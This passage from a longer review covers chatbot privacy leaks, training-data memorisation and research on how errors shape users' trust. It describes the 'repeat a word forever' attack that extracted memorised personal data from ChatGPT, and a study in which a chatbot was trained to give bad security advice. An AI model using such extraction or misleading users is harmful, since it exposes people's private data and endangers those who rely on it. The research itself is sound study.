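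The researchers then repeated single actions on nine of the general sites to see what triggered the leaks. Six sites sent the title or the prompt as soon as the user submitted a message, and all nine did so when the user opened an earlier conversation. On most sites, the tracker read the page title. You.com put the whole prompt in the page's web address, where any tracker that reports addresses would pick it up. On three sites, a Microsoft tool called Clarity, which lets site owners replay a visitor's session, read the text on the page itself.

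The study found no leaks of titles or prompts from Claude, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot. This is weaker evidence for Gemini and Copilot, because Google and Microsoft run large tracking networks and the study did not count traffic to a chatbot's own company. ChatGPT sent titles to Meta, and Grok sent them to Google, until both companies removed the trackers during the study.

This may not count as a leak, because the site owners installed the trackers themselves and most of their privacy policies mention them. The researchers accepted every cookie request, which some users would refuse. They showed that the data left the browser, but not that anyone at Google or Meta read it or used it to choose advertisements. A title is also only a few words long, so someone whose question about divorce reaches an advertising company this way has lost much less privacy than someone whose whole conversation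 is open to strangers. These 21 sites therefore don't belong in a count of exposed databases.

Still, this is data leakage, because it exposes data to companies the user did not intend to share it with. Users who read about "page views" in a policy don't learn that a page view includes the subject of their conversation. The email address makes this worse, because a company can use it to connect the conversation to a named person. Many sites scrambled the address first, but a company that already has someone's address can scramble it in the same way and compare the results.

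Bekos and colleagues cite an audit of four chatbots that found the web addresses of conversations going to trackers. Anyone with the address of a shared conversation can open it, but the address of a private one should work only for someone who can log in to the account.

### A fault that mixed up users' data

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own history. OpenAI took the service offline and explained the cause in *March 20 ChatGPT outage* (2023).

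ChatGPT's servers kept frequently used account data in a fast store called Redis. They sent requests to it over shared connections and collected the answers in the same order. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, that answer stayed in the queue, and the next request on the same connection received it. Usually the answer was of the wrong type and caused an error, but sometimes the type happened to match and the server showed one user's data to another. The bug was in a free software library that OpenAI used, and it became serious that morning because OpenAI had accidentally made a change that caused many more cancellations.

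Some users may also have seen the first message of another person's new conversation. OpenAI later found that the same bug, which did not involve the language model, had exposed payment details for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The details included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards, but not full card numbers.

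### Routers and model hosts

Many apps send each prompt to a router, a service that forwards it to one of many companies that run models. One router, OpenRouter, offers more than 600 models from over 80 such companies (Rašić, 2026, *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*). Encryption protects the prompt as it travels between computers, but each company that handles it decrypts it. Users of these apps rarely know which companies these are.

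Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, tested whether widely used AI services keep prompts private. Moore's team at the security company Dragos sent these services about two million prompts between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained secrets that the team used nowhere else, such as a password, a web address, or a key to an empty account on Amazon's cloud service. If anyone tried to use a secret, the team could see the attempt and identify the prompt it came from and the company that had handled that prompt.

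Moore found that attackers had broken into at least three companies that run models. None of the three knew until Moore told them. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the largest theft, the attackers took about 200 Amazon keys during a few short periods in late October. The stolen data included every request the team sent to that company in those periods. One key that the team planted on 21 October was in use the next day and for three weeks afterwards.

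The overall rate of 0.01%, or two hundred keys out of two million prompts, doesn't measure an ordinary user's risk, because the team spread its prompts over many companies and several months. Someone whose app used the wrong company at the wrong time would have had everything they sent stolen. The method also misses thieves who read a prompt but never try the secret in it, so the true number of stolen prompts could be much higher.

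Private data can also leak without a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a marketplace that sends requests to the reseller with the lowest price. Resellers could read and keep customers' prompts just by turning on logging. The resellers Moore traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to the team's test servers with passwords from the prompts.

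Privacy settings often failed to protect prompts. Many routers offer "zero data retention", a promise that no company involved will store the prompt after answering it. In two of the three breaches, the stolen prompts included some sent with this setting. Moore's team also sent prompts containing web addresses to one Chinese AI laboratory's models. The laboratory's systems opened the addresses in more than half of these prompts, and in about two-thirds of those the team had marked as not for collection or storage.

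A visit to a web address is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than the use of a stolen key, because automatic security checks also open links. After OpenRouter reported a problem to the Chinese developer MiniMax, the company said that its security system had copied addresses from some requests, stored them and opened some of them, and that it had found no sign of prompts reaching outsiders. Large American companies also opened some of the planted addresses. Even if all these systems were harmless, they copied part of a prompt that the customer had asked not to have stored. Security checks are a less convincing explanation for another planted address, which turned up in an internal chat at a Chinese company 24 days after the team had sent it.

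OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that the findings did not show a breach of OpenRouter itself. The company removed three unnamed providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 "endpoints" (each is one provider's version of one model), in some cases only as a precaution. It also began adapting Moore's method so it can run such tests regularly.

Rašić argues that there was no security breach and that the system worked as designed, except that some providers broke their promises. This fairly describes the ignored privacy settings, but not the three companies that attackers had broken into. Constantin (2026) quotes a better summary of those cases, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside", in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*.

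### Open databases

The largest known leaks of chatbot conversations come from insecure storage. Chat & Ask AI kept its users' conversations in Firebase, a Google database service for apps. The developer, Codeway, had left a setting that let outsiders easily register as "authenticated" users and read the database. A researcher who goes by Harry found the problem and told 404 Media that he could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. He downloaded a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users to check their contents. Each user's file held their complete chat history, the times of their messages and the name they had given the chatbot.

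Harry told Codeway on 20 January 2026, and the company fixed the fault within hours, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. It is unclear how long the database had been open or whether anyone else had copied it. Malwarebytes reports that data from users of Codeway's other apps was exposed too. Harry then scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the same fault in 103 of them. This suggests that the mistake is common, though not that half of all apps have it, since he was looking for vulnerable ones.

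In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported an even larger collection of exposed files, belonging to 302.ai, a service that gives its customers access to models from several developers. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that 17.6 million files were open to anyone on the internet. Most of the data was images, video and sound. More than 144,000 of the files, under 1% of the total, were chat logs, and some contained home addresses and dates of birth. The researchers found no evidence that criminals had downloaded anything.

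Some of those logs came from the customer service chatbot of a well-known maker of sex dolls. The company's customers had probably never heard of 302.ai, so they could hardly have judged whether to trust it.

AI developers have also left databases open. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found an open DeepSeek database that included users' chat histories (Nolan, 2025, *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*).

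In all these cases, the researchers can measure how much data was exposed but not how much of it strangers read. The figure of 300 million exposed messages, for example, counts messages that somebody could have read. Harry, who read a sample, is the only person known to have read any of them.

### Shared links in search results

Most chatbots let users share a conversation as a web page that anyone with the address can open. Search engines discover pages by following links, so if somebody posts the address in public, a search engine may list the conversation unless the page includes an instruction not to.

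In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT's sharing window included a checkbox that let search engines find the shared conversation. At the end of July, the magazine Fast Company reported that Google was listing about 4,500 shared conversations, some about mental health or abuse. OpenAI removed the checkbox, called it a short-lived experiment and worked to get the pages out of search results. The users had ticked the box themselves, but many seem not to have understood what it did.

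A year later, Google was listing thousands of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, according to *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer* (Staunstrup, 2026), which notes that OpenAI, Meta and Grok had already had similar problems. *Claude Shared Chats Surface in Search Results* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the conversations included CVs, cryptocurrency wallets and API keys, which let programs use paid services. People had also published small apps they had built with Claude, including a therapy app and a dashboard that seemed to analyse medical bills, according to *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data* (Cox, 2026). Anthropic has since fixed the problem.

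The pages were exposed without a break-in, and the companies could say that users had made them public. But after 2025 every developer had reason to know that users confuse sending a link to a colleague with publishing it to the world.

### What shared conversations reveal

In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues examined how much private information shared chatbot conversations contain. In August 2025 they gathered links to such conversations from search engines and public web archives. They analysed 100,342 conversations, mostly from ChatGPT, with some from Gemini and Copilot. A program first replaced obvious personal details, such as email addresses, with codes. A language model running on the researchers' own computer then searched each user's messages for private details and rated how risky they were.

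It found private information in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1%. The share was 7% for ChatGPT, 10% for Gemini and 37% for Copilot, although the Copilot sample was small. About three-quarters of the 9,623 problems were low-risk, such as a place name that would not identify anyone without other details. 21% were high-risk, and 2.6% (247) were critical, a category that includes working passwords and the health records of identifiable people.

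The 8.1% is probably too low. Mollaeefar and colleagues point out that people had chosen to share these conversations, so unshared ones may well contain more. Their own accuracy check gives another reason. Three experts read 200 of the conversations. Of the 83 that the model had flagged, the experts agreed with 69. Of the 117 it had passed, they found private information in 31. If both groups were typical, the true share would be

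0.081 × 69/83 + 0.919 × 31/117 ≈ 0.31

or nearly a third. This depends on how the researchers chose the 200 conversations, so it is only a rough indication. The model also made mistakes in the other direction. It flagged about twice as many locations as the experts did, often because someone had merely named a city, and locations were the largest category in the results.

Long conversations were riskier. About 2% of the conversations were so long that the researchers had to split them for analysis, and 20% of these contained private information. In those, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the user's messages. The researchers suggest that people may become less careful as they get comfortable with the chatbot, but say the task could explain the pattern equally well. Someone who wants help with a letter might discuss the wording first and supply the names and addresses at the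 end. Either way, a person who shares a long conversation because of how it began may not remember the private details they gave later.

### How models memorise personal data

A model can also leak its training data. Language models mostly learn general patterns, but they also memorise some passages word for word. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2021) demonstrated this with GPT-2. The researchers had the model generate 600,000 pieces of text, picked out 1,800 that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 were in its training data. Of these, 46 contained people's names and another 32 contained contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses.

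Researchers have to confirm that a phone number came from the training data, because a chatbot can also invent a convincing one. ChatGPT falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he was a murderer but got his home town right, so only part of the answer can have come from real data. To prove memorisation, researchers need to find the passage in the training text, which companies rarely publish.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) gives a common definition of memorization. A passage in the training data counts as "extractable with k tokens of context" if the model reproduces it exactly when given the k tokens (words or parts of words) directly before it. The model must always choose the most likely next token. Researchers test this on a sample of training passages, often with 50 tokens of context and the next 50 tokens as the passage,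 and report the share that the model reproduces.

By this measure GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), had memorised at least 1% of its training data. The share rose with model size, the number of times a passage appeared in the training data, and the length of the context.

The definition misses some passages, since chatbots do not always choose the most likely token and users can try more than once. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that takes repeated attempts into account, in *Measuring Memorization in Language Models via Probabilistic Extraction* (2025). If a model writes a passage with probability q on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in n attempts is

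1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone looking for a particular person's details can make that many.

Training a chatbot to be helpful hides memorised text without removing it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed this with ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They asked it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, and after a while it began to write other text instead, some of it copied from its training data. For about $200 they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages. Around 17% of the outputs they examined contained memorised personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

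Most of this evidence is about text that was already on the public web, so memorisation exposed little that a determined searcher could not have found. The danger is greater when a company trains on private conversations. Users of several chatbots have to opt out to prevent this.

### What reduces memorisation

The simplest remedy is to remove repeated passages from the training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models wrote out a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Removing duplicates takes little computing power and tends to make models slightly better. It does not help when a model memorises a passage that appears only once.

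Developers can also delete names and numbers before training, or block replies that copy the training data, but neither method catches everything. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) showed that a filter for exact copies lets through text with small changes, such as different capital letters or spacing.

Only one method comes with a mathematical guarantee. In differentially private training, the developer limits how much each passage can change the model and adds random noise to every adjustment. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one passage, and let M be the training procedure. For any set S of possible resulting models,

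Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that training would have been nearly as likely to produce the same model without the passage, so the model can reveal little about the passage. The second number, δ, allows for a tiny chance that this fails. In 2025, Google trained a small model called VaultGemma in this way, with ε = 2 and a negligible δ. Anything that had a one-in-a-million chance of happening without a given passage then has at most about a 7.4-in-a-million chance with it, because e² is about 7.4.

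Google found no detectable memorisation in VaultGemma, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, which few companies would accept. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers only single passages of 1,024 tokens, so the model can still learn someone's address if it appears in hundreds of passages.

### Iruda

In December 2020 the South Korean company Scatter Lab released Iruda, a chatbot with the character of a 20-year-old female student, on Facebook Messenger. It attracted some 750,000 users in about three weeks. Users soon noticed that it said it hated lesbians and made demeaning remarks about disabled people, and that its replies sometimes contained what looked like real names, addresses and bank details. Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021.

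Scatter Lab trained its chatbot Iruda on messages from another of its products, an app called Science of Love. People uploaded their private messages with a partner to the app to learn how the partner felt about them. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the company had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people to train Iruda without removing names, phone numbers or addresses.

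Iruda picked its replies from a database of about 100 million real messages sent by women in their twenties, rather than writing them one word at a time. When it gave out an address, it was most likely repeating a sentence that somebody had once typed to a partner or friend, so memorisation was probably not the main cause of the leak. The same design helps explain some of the hate speech, because people say things in private that they would never say to a stranger. Scatter Lab had filters for offensive words, but these could not recognise prejudice expressed in ordinary language.

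In April 2021 the commission ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, about $93,000. The company argued that users had agreed to let it use their messages for "developing new services". The commission replied that people who had signed up for relationship advice could not have expected this to include a chatbot that spoke to strangers. It also found that Scatter Lab had collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent, and had posted some of the messages on the software site GitHub. The decision covered only personal data, not the hate speech.

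In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded compensation to some of the people who had sued over Iruda's use of their messages. The awards ranged from 100,000 to 400,000 won per person, at most about $300. By then Scatter Lab had released a second version of Iruda, which writes new sentences instead of reusing stored ones.

### What regulators have done

Italy took the best-known action against a chatbot. On 30 March 2023, ten days after ChatGPT showed users each other's data, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It cited the leak and also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, told people too little about it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding a privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data.

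In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to report the March 2023 fault to it, and ordered the company to run a public information campaign. OpenAI said the fine was almost 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. It appealed, and in March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine. ChatGPT remains available in Italy. OpenAI had set up its European headquarters in Ireland during the investigation, so the Irish regulator now leads its supervision.

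South Korea responded to the same fault sooner and with a much smaller fine. In July 2023 its commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, about $3,000, for failing to report within 24 hours that the fault had affected 687 people in the country. It did not fine OpenAI for the fault itself.

The Korean commission also investigated DeepSeek, and in April 2025 it announced that the company had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to a firm owned by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. DeepSeek said it had stopped. In May 2026 Bekos and colleagues found DeepSeek's website sending conversation titles and users' email addresses to ByteDance. This was a different kind of data, collected from an American location through a web tracker, so the finding does not show that DeepSeek broke its word to the commission.

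In the United States, users have filed class actions against OpenAI and Perplexity over trackers on the companies' websites. The courts may have to decide whether sending a conversation's title to an advertising company counts as disclosing the conversation.

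## What a wrong answer does to a user's trust

A wrong answer can lower a user's trust only if the user finds out that it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong and a user checks one answer in ten, roughly at random. Out of 100 answers, the user on average catches one error and misses nine. If the user assumes the unchecked answers are right, the chatbot will seem to be right 99% of the time.

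### Citations that few people look at

Many chatbots now attach links to their answers, which should make errors easier to catch. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how these links affect trust. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw plain answers, and others saw answers with one or five numbered citations. For some of those who saw citations, the links led to pages that Google had found for that answer. For the rest, the researchers picked pages at random from those found for other people's questions.

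Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After the researchers adjusted for age, politics and other differences between participants, relevant citations added 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random citations added about 0.13 points, 0.27 less than relevant ones.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their evidence is weak. The increase was only 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, and their analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Still, random citations clearly didn't push trust much below the level for plain answers, although one might expect links to unrelated pages to do so.

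The likely reason is that few participants looked at the citations. They could see a citation's web address by holding the mouse over its number, but did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%). Even that figure overstates how often they checked sources, since seeing an address is much less than reading the page, and some participants may have passed the mouse over a number by accident.

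Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. The researchers borrow from the philosopher Annette Baier the idea that to trust people is to stop monitoring them, which suggests that users are more likely to check an answer they already doubt. Checking may also have lowered participants' trust. The experiment can't show which came first, because participants decided for themselves what to check.

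One result suggests that checking had little lasting effect. Participants who looked at a random citation did not trust the chatbot's next few answers any less. Perhaps they didn't notice that the link was irrelevant, or they blamed the link and not the answer, which may well have been correct.

### Some people always check and others never do

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) made checking much easier. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page and a web search button below it. The chatbot was wrong half the time. For example, when asked which individual man-eating animal had killed the most people, it might name the malaria mosquito instead of a tigress from Champawat in India. Participants earned a small bonus for correct answers, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited.

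Most people either always checked or never did. Eighty-two participants opened a website other than an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 never opened one. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked it, probably because wrong answers looked much like right ones.

Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other sites. Yazan and colleagues attribute this to trust that people already had before the experiment, but they measured trust at the end. Some participants may have reported low trust because they had checked the chatbot's answers and found errors.

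Checking did not always help, either. Participants who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. Online sources conflict on the questions they were asked, so a search could easily turn up a page with the same mistake as the chatbot. Feeling familiar with a topic made participants more likely to accept a wrong answer. A friendly version of the chatbot, which used emojis and began with "Amazing question!", roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with it when it was wrong.

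People probably check less in everyday life than they did in this study, where they had a bonus for accuracy, a search button on the page and software recording their browsing. Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, watched 20 people with no training in data visualisation use ChatGPT to make and interpret charts. In 26 of the 60 sessions, ChatGPT produced a chart that was hard or impossible to use, the participant wrote down a false conclusion, or both. Several participants said they were sceptical of ChatGPT, and one said it could get "pretty big things wrong", but Lee and colleagues counted only three attempts to verify the data or the calculations.

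Some of the errors would have been hard to spot. Two participants got almost identical line charts of film budgets and revenues, neither of which looked wrong on its own, but the charts showed opposite trends because ChatGPT had plotted yearly averages in one and yearly totals in the other.

People say they are more careful than this. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% said they always verified what a chatbot told them, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. The 38% is close to the share who opened a website for every question in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, but far higher than the 9.8% of answers that Ding and colleagues' participants checked. Some of the people who said they always verified also admitted to relying on a chatbot's summaries without question. They may not have thought of a summary as a factual claim to be verified.

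### What confident errors do to people's bets

Researchers who study what happens after a user notices an error usually make sure that every participant notices it. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) did this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer from a simulated AI system and the system's confidence as a percentage. For each one, they bet up to ten cents on whether the answer was right, and then learned whether it was. The questions had fictional premises so that nobody could look up the answers.

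For the control group, the system was right about 70% of the time. Its confidence was a useful guide because it ranged from 45% to 85% when the system was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. Another group saw ten questions like these, then five that the system answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence, then 45 more normal questions.

Those five answers had a lasting effect. The control group bet 7 cents on average, while the group that had seen the confident errors bet 5. The control group also judged 89% of answers correctly, compared with 78% for the other group. The researchers compared each person's bets before and after the errors and found a drop of 1.4 cents. Correct answers given with low confidence also reduced people's bets, but by less.

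Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Change in each person's bets | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ |
| 1 | −0.5¢ (could be chance) | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ |
| 3 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ |
| 5 | −1.4¢ | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ |
| 7 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ |
| 9 | −0.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ |

A single error may have had no effect, but three or more clearly reduced the bets. Beyond five, further errors did not reduce them any more. The bets did not directly measure trust in the system, because participants were betting on their own judgement and could bet ten cents that the system was wrong. After nine confident errors in a row, some of them had perhaps learned to bet against it. That would also explain why this group judged only 72% of answers correctly between the system's return to normal and question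 40.

A low bet therefore means that people were unsure whether they could tell a good answer from a bad one. This is close, but not identical, to a chatbot user's trust. The game also differs from ordinary use because the system gave a number for its confidence. Most chatbots express confidence only through their tone, and tend to sound sure of everything.

### Errors in trivia answers and financial advice

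An error may do more harm when the user has little experience with the system. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. After each answer, participants rated their trust in the model and the answer's reliability.

Participants' trust dropped immediately after a wrong answer, then recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. They soon rated individual answers as reliable again, but their trust in the model took far longer to recover, and some still said they distrusted it after a long run of correct answers. Participants therefore judged the current answer, which they could often check against general knowledge, separately from what the model might do next.

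Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may do irrevocable damage, but their participants saw only 17 more answers, too few to show that the damage is permanent. No group saw its first error late, so the study also doesn't show that early errors are worse than late ones.

The participants in the betting game met five confident errors in a row, but these people reacted to one. So did the participants in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025), who were South Koreans aged 20 to 50 who had invested in funds. In a first experiment, 189 people read identical investment advice attributed to either a human expert or an AI adviser. They trusted the AI slightly more, rating it 4.79 out of 7, compared with 4.44 for the human.

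In the second experiment, 294 people received advice in three rounds. Everybody got good advice in the first round. In the second, some learned that the fund they had chosen on the adviser's recommendation had lost money, and their trust fell. The effect was large by the usual conventions (η² = 0.141), with the error accounting for about 14% of the variation in trust scores. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the bad advice and regained more by the third round.

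Caution is needed here because the participants were imagining an investment and had no money of their own at stake. Sensible investments also often lose money, so a fund's loss doesn't prove the advice was bad, while a chatbot that cites a non-existent case has made a much clearer mistake.

Han and Ko also asked whether people intended to go on using the adviser, but an intention is still only something people say.

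### Following advice one does not trust

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) observed 15 people setting up a work laptop with the help of a cybersecurity chatbot. The researchers told them the study was testing how useful the chatbot was. For the first three of five tasks, the chatbot gave mostly sound advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly replaced it with a version they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or turning off the automatic screen lock.

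Many participants sensed that something was wrong with the bad chatbot. The researchers classified only 11 of its 28 ratings as trusting, compared with 34 of 42 for the good one. Still, participants followed the bad advice in 16 of the 30 tasks. One participant had "little confidence" in the chatbot's instructions for setting up a firewall, but followed them for lack of experience with firewalls.

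Others found excuses for the chatbot. One participant thought it was trying to save time and had forgotten about security. Another rejected its advice to disable the screen lock but rated it more trustworthy than in the previous task, apparently because its directions for finding the setting had been accurate. Lit and colleagues repeatedly saw that people were more inclined to believe what the chatbot said about security when it correctly told them which button to click, and trusted it less when the button wasn't there.

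Lee and colleagues found something similar in the chart study, where seven participants said they trusted ChatGPT partly because it could follow their instructions. In both studies, people judged the chatbot by what they could see and extended that judgement to things they couldn't check. This works less well for a chatbot than for a human expert. A person who knows where every setting is probably knows something about security too, but a chatbot can be excellent at one and poor at the other.

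Fifteen people are too few to give a reliable rate, and the laboratory setting made compliance more likely because participants had no internet access and were instructed to ask the chatbot. One reported trusting it "because I was told to use it". Employees whose company gives them an official chatbot may well feel the same way.

### What users report about themselves

The experiments suggest that noticing errors usually lowers trust. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 51% of respondents said that hallucinations had reduced their trust, 31% significantly and 20% slightly. The other 49% said that their trust had not changed.

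But the 49% who reported unchanged trust include people who had no error to react to. Of the 187 chatbot users in the survey, 32% had never noticed a hallucination or weren't sure whether they had. If all of them reported unchanged trust, only 17 of the 49 percentage points came from the 68% who had noticed one, and three-quarters of that group would have lost some trust. This is an extreme case, and the true share is probably lower, because a few people lost trust only when they saw the survey's own example of a hallucination. Still, the survey doesn't show that half of users trust chatbots just as much after noticing an error.

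The two kinds of study also measure change differently. An experimenter asks people to rate their trust just before and just after an error, and can detect a fall of half a point on a seven-point scale. Someone answering a survey has to remember how much they trusted ChatGPT months ago, and after such a small fall may sincerely call their trust "unchanged". Their trust may also have recovered by then.

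Unlike participants in an experiment, everyday users can also stop asking a chatbot for facts and keep using it for tasks such as rewording emails, where a false statement is less likely to hurt them. Some respondents had expected errors from the start and had little trust to lose. One wrote that the experience had made them "a bit suspicious" but that they used ChatGPT as much as before.

Surveys of users are also biased towards showing unchanged trust, because people who gave up on chatbots after a bad experience are less likely to take part. But a survey that explains hallucinations before asking about trust may prompt some people to report a loss they had not felt before. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

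### A simple model of how trust changes

A small model helps to compare these findings. It is an illustration, and none of the studies used it. Suppose a user's trust is the share of past experiences with a chatbot that were good. If g is the number of good experiences and b the number of bad ones, then

trust = g / (g + b)

A user with 18 good and 2 bad experiences has a trust of 18/20, or 90%. After one more error, trust falls to 18/21, or about 86%. If the user takes errors harder and counts this one as five bad experiences, trust falls instead to 18/25, or 72%.

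| | Error counts once | Error counts five times |
|---|---|---|
| Trust straight after the error | 86% | 72% |
| After 10 correct answers | 90% | 80% |
| After 20 correct answers | 93% | 84% |
| Correct answers needed to return to 90% | 9 | 45 |

If an error counts w times and the user's trust was T before it, the user needs w × T/(1 − T) correct answers to get back to T. This number is higher for users who trusted the chatbot more. After an error that counts once, a user whose trust was 90% needs 9 correct answers, and one whose trust was 99% needs 99.

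The more experience a user has, the less one error lowers their trust. Someone with 180 good and 20 bad experiences also starts at 90%, but one error lowers their trust by less than half a percentage point. This may be another reason experiments show larger effects than surveys. Participants in an experiment have known the system for a few minutes, while many of Ryser and colleagues' respondents had used ChatGPT weekly or daily.

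The model fits the trivia study quite well. It predicts a sudden drop followed by a recovery that slows, as in the right-hand column, where the first ten correct answers restore eight points and the next ten only about four.

It also fits an experiment that was not about chatbots. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants made a prediction, saw one from an AI system and could then revise their own. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI:

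weight of advice = (revised prediction − first prediction) / (AI's prediction − first prediction)

Someone who first said 40%, saw the AI's prediction of 60% and changed to 50% has a weight of 0.5. A negative weight means the person moved away from the prediction.

Some participants learned after each couple what had really happened, so they saw the AI's mistakes as well as its successes. Overall, they relied on it more than the other participants did. The model predicts this for a system that is usually right, as long as users don't weigh its errors too heavily. But when people had followed the AI and done worse than their own first guess, they relied on it less for later couples and often moved away from its predictions. Ahn and colleagues found this drop in an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than their main result.

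The model does not predict the bets in the betting game. If participants had simply kept count, the difference between the groups' bets should have shrunk as normal answers diluted the five confident errors. By question 30, the system had been right about 70% of the time for the control group and 58% for the other group. By question 50, the second figure had risen to 63%, which reduced the gap in accuracy from about 12 points to 7. The gap in bets did not narrow. It was 1.2 cents up to question 40 and 1.5 cents after it.

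Giving the errors more weight doesn't solve this, because the gap would start wider but still shrink. Participants may have concluded that the system's confidence was no longer a safe guide, which a count can't represent. Similarly, a chatbot user who discovers an invented court case may decide that a precise citation is no longer evidence that a case exists.

### One topic or the whole system

The model has only one count, so an error about law would lower trust in answers about recipes as much as trust in answers about law. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether distrust spreads like this. They mixed trivia questions with mathematics questions and put the confident errors in only one kind. Bets fell by 0.94 cents for the kind with the errors and by 0.53 cents for the other.

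A better model would therefore keep a separate count for each topic, and give an error in one topic a little more than half its weight in the others. The fraction probably depends on how similar the topics seem. Participants in the game could see which kind of question they were getting, while a chatbot user has to decide where one topic ends and the next begins. A lawyer who catches a false case citation might become wary of all case law, of everything with a citation, or of ChatGPT in general.

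In the cybersecurity study, trust in wrong answers varied more by topic, though the evidence is much weaker. Only one of six participants trusted the bad advice about screen locks, but four trusted the bad advice to install several antivirus programs at once. The difference seems to come from what people knew. Most could see why an unlocked screen is risky, but two antivirus programs sound safer than one to anyone who doesn't know that they interfere with each other.

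### When lower trust is better calibrated

If the chatbot is right 75% of the time on that kind of question, the user whose trust fell from 90% to 72% went from 15 points too trusting to only 3 points too distrustful. If it is right 95% of the time, the user went from 5 points too distrustful to 23.

Lower average trust also does little good if users can't tell good answers from bad ones. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people with less trust in chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong and worse when it was right, so the two effects cancelled out. In the betting game, participants became more cautious after the confident errors but also worse at judging the answers. They then earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 for the control group. Their caution made sense while the confidence scores were misleading, but it cost them money once the scores were informative again.

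Counting errors five times looks irrational, and for a user who notices every error it is. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the trust of such a user settles at

0.9 / (0.9 + 5 × 0.1) ≈ 64%

which is far too low. But most users miss errors. Someone who notices only one in five sees 98 apparently good answers and 2 bad ones in every 100. Counting each of those two errors five times gives 98/108, or about 91%, which is almost exactly right. A strong reaction to a noticed error can therefore make up for the errors that the user missed.

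This works only if the user misses errors at about the same rate in every subject, but people catch more errors in subjects they know. With the same habit and the same chatbot, a user's trust would settle at 64% in a field where they catch every error and climb towards 100% in a field where they catch none. Self-represented litigants who ask a chatbot about the law are close to the second case.

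## Whether the kind of failure matters, and what repairs trust

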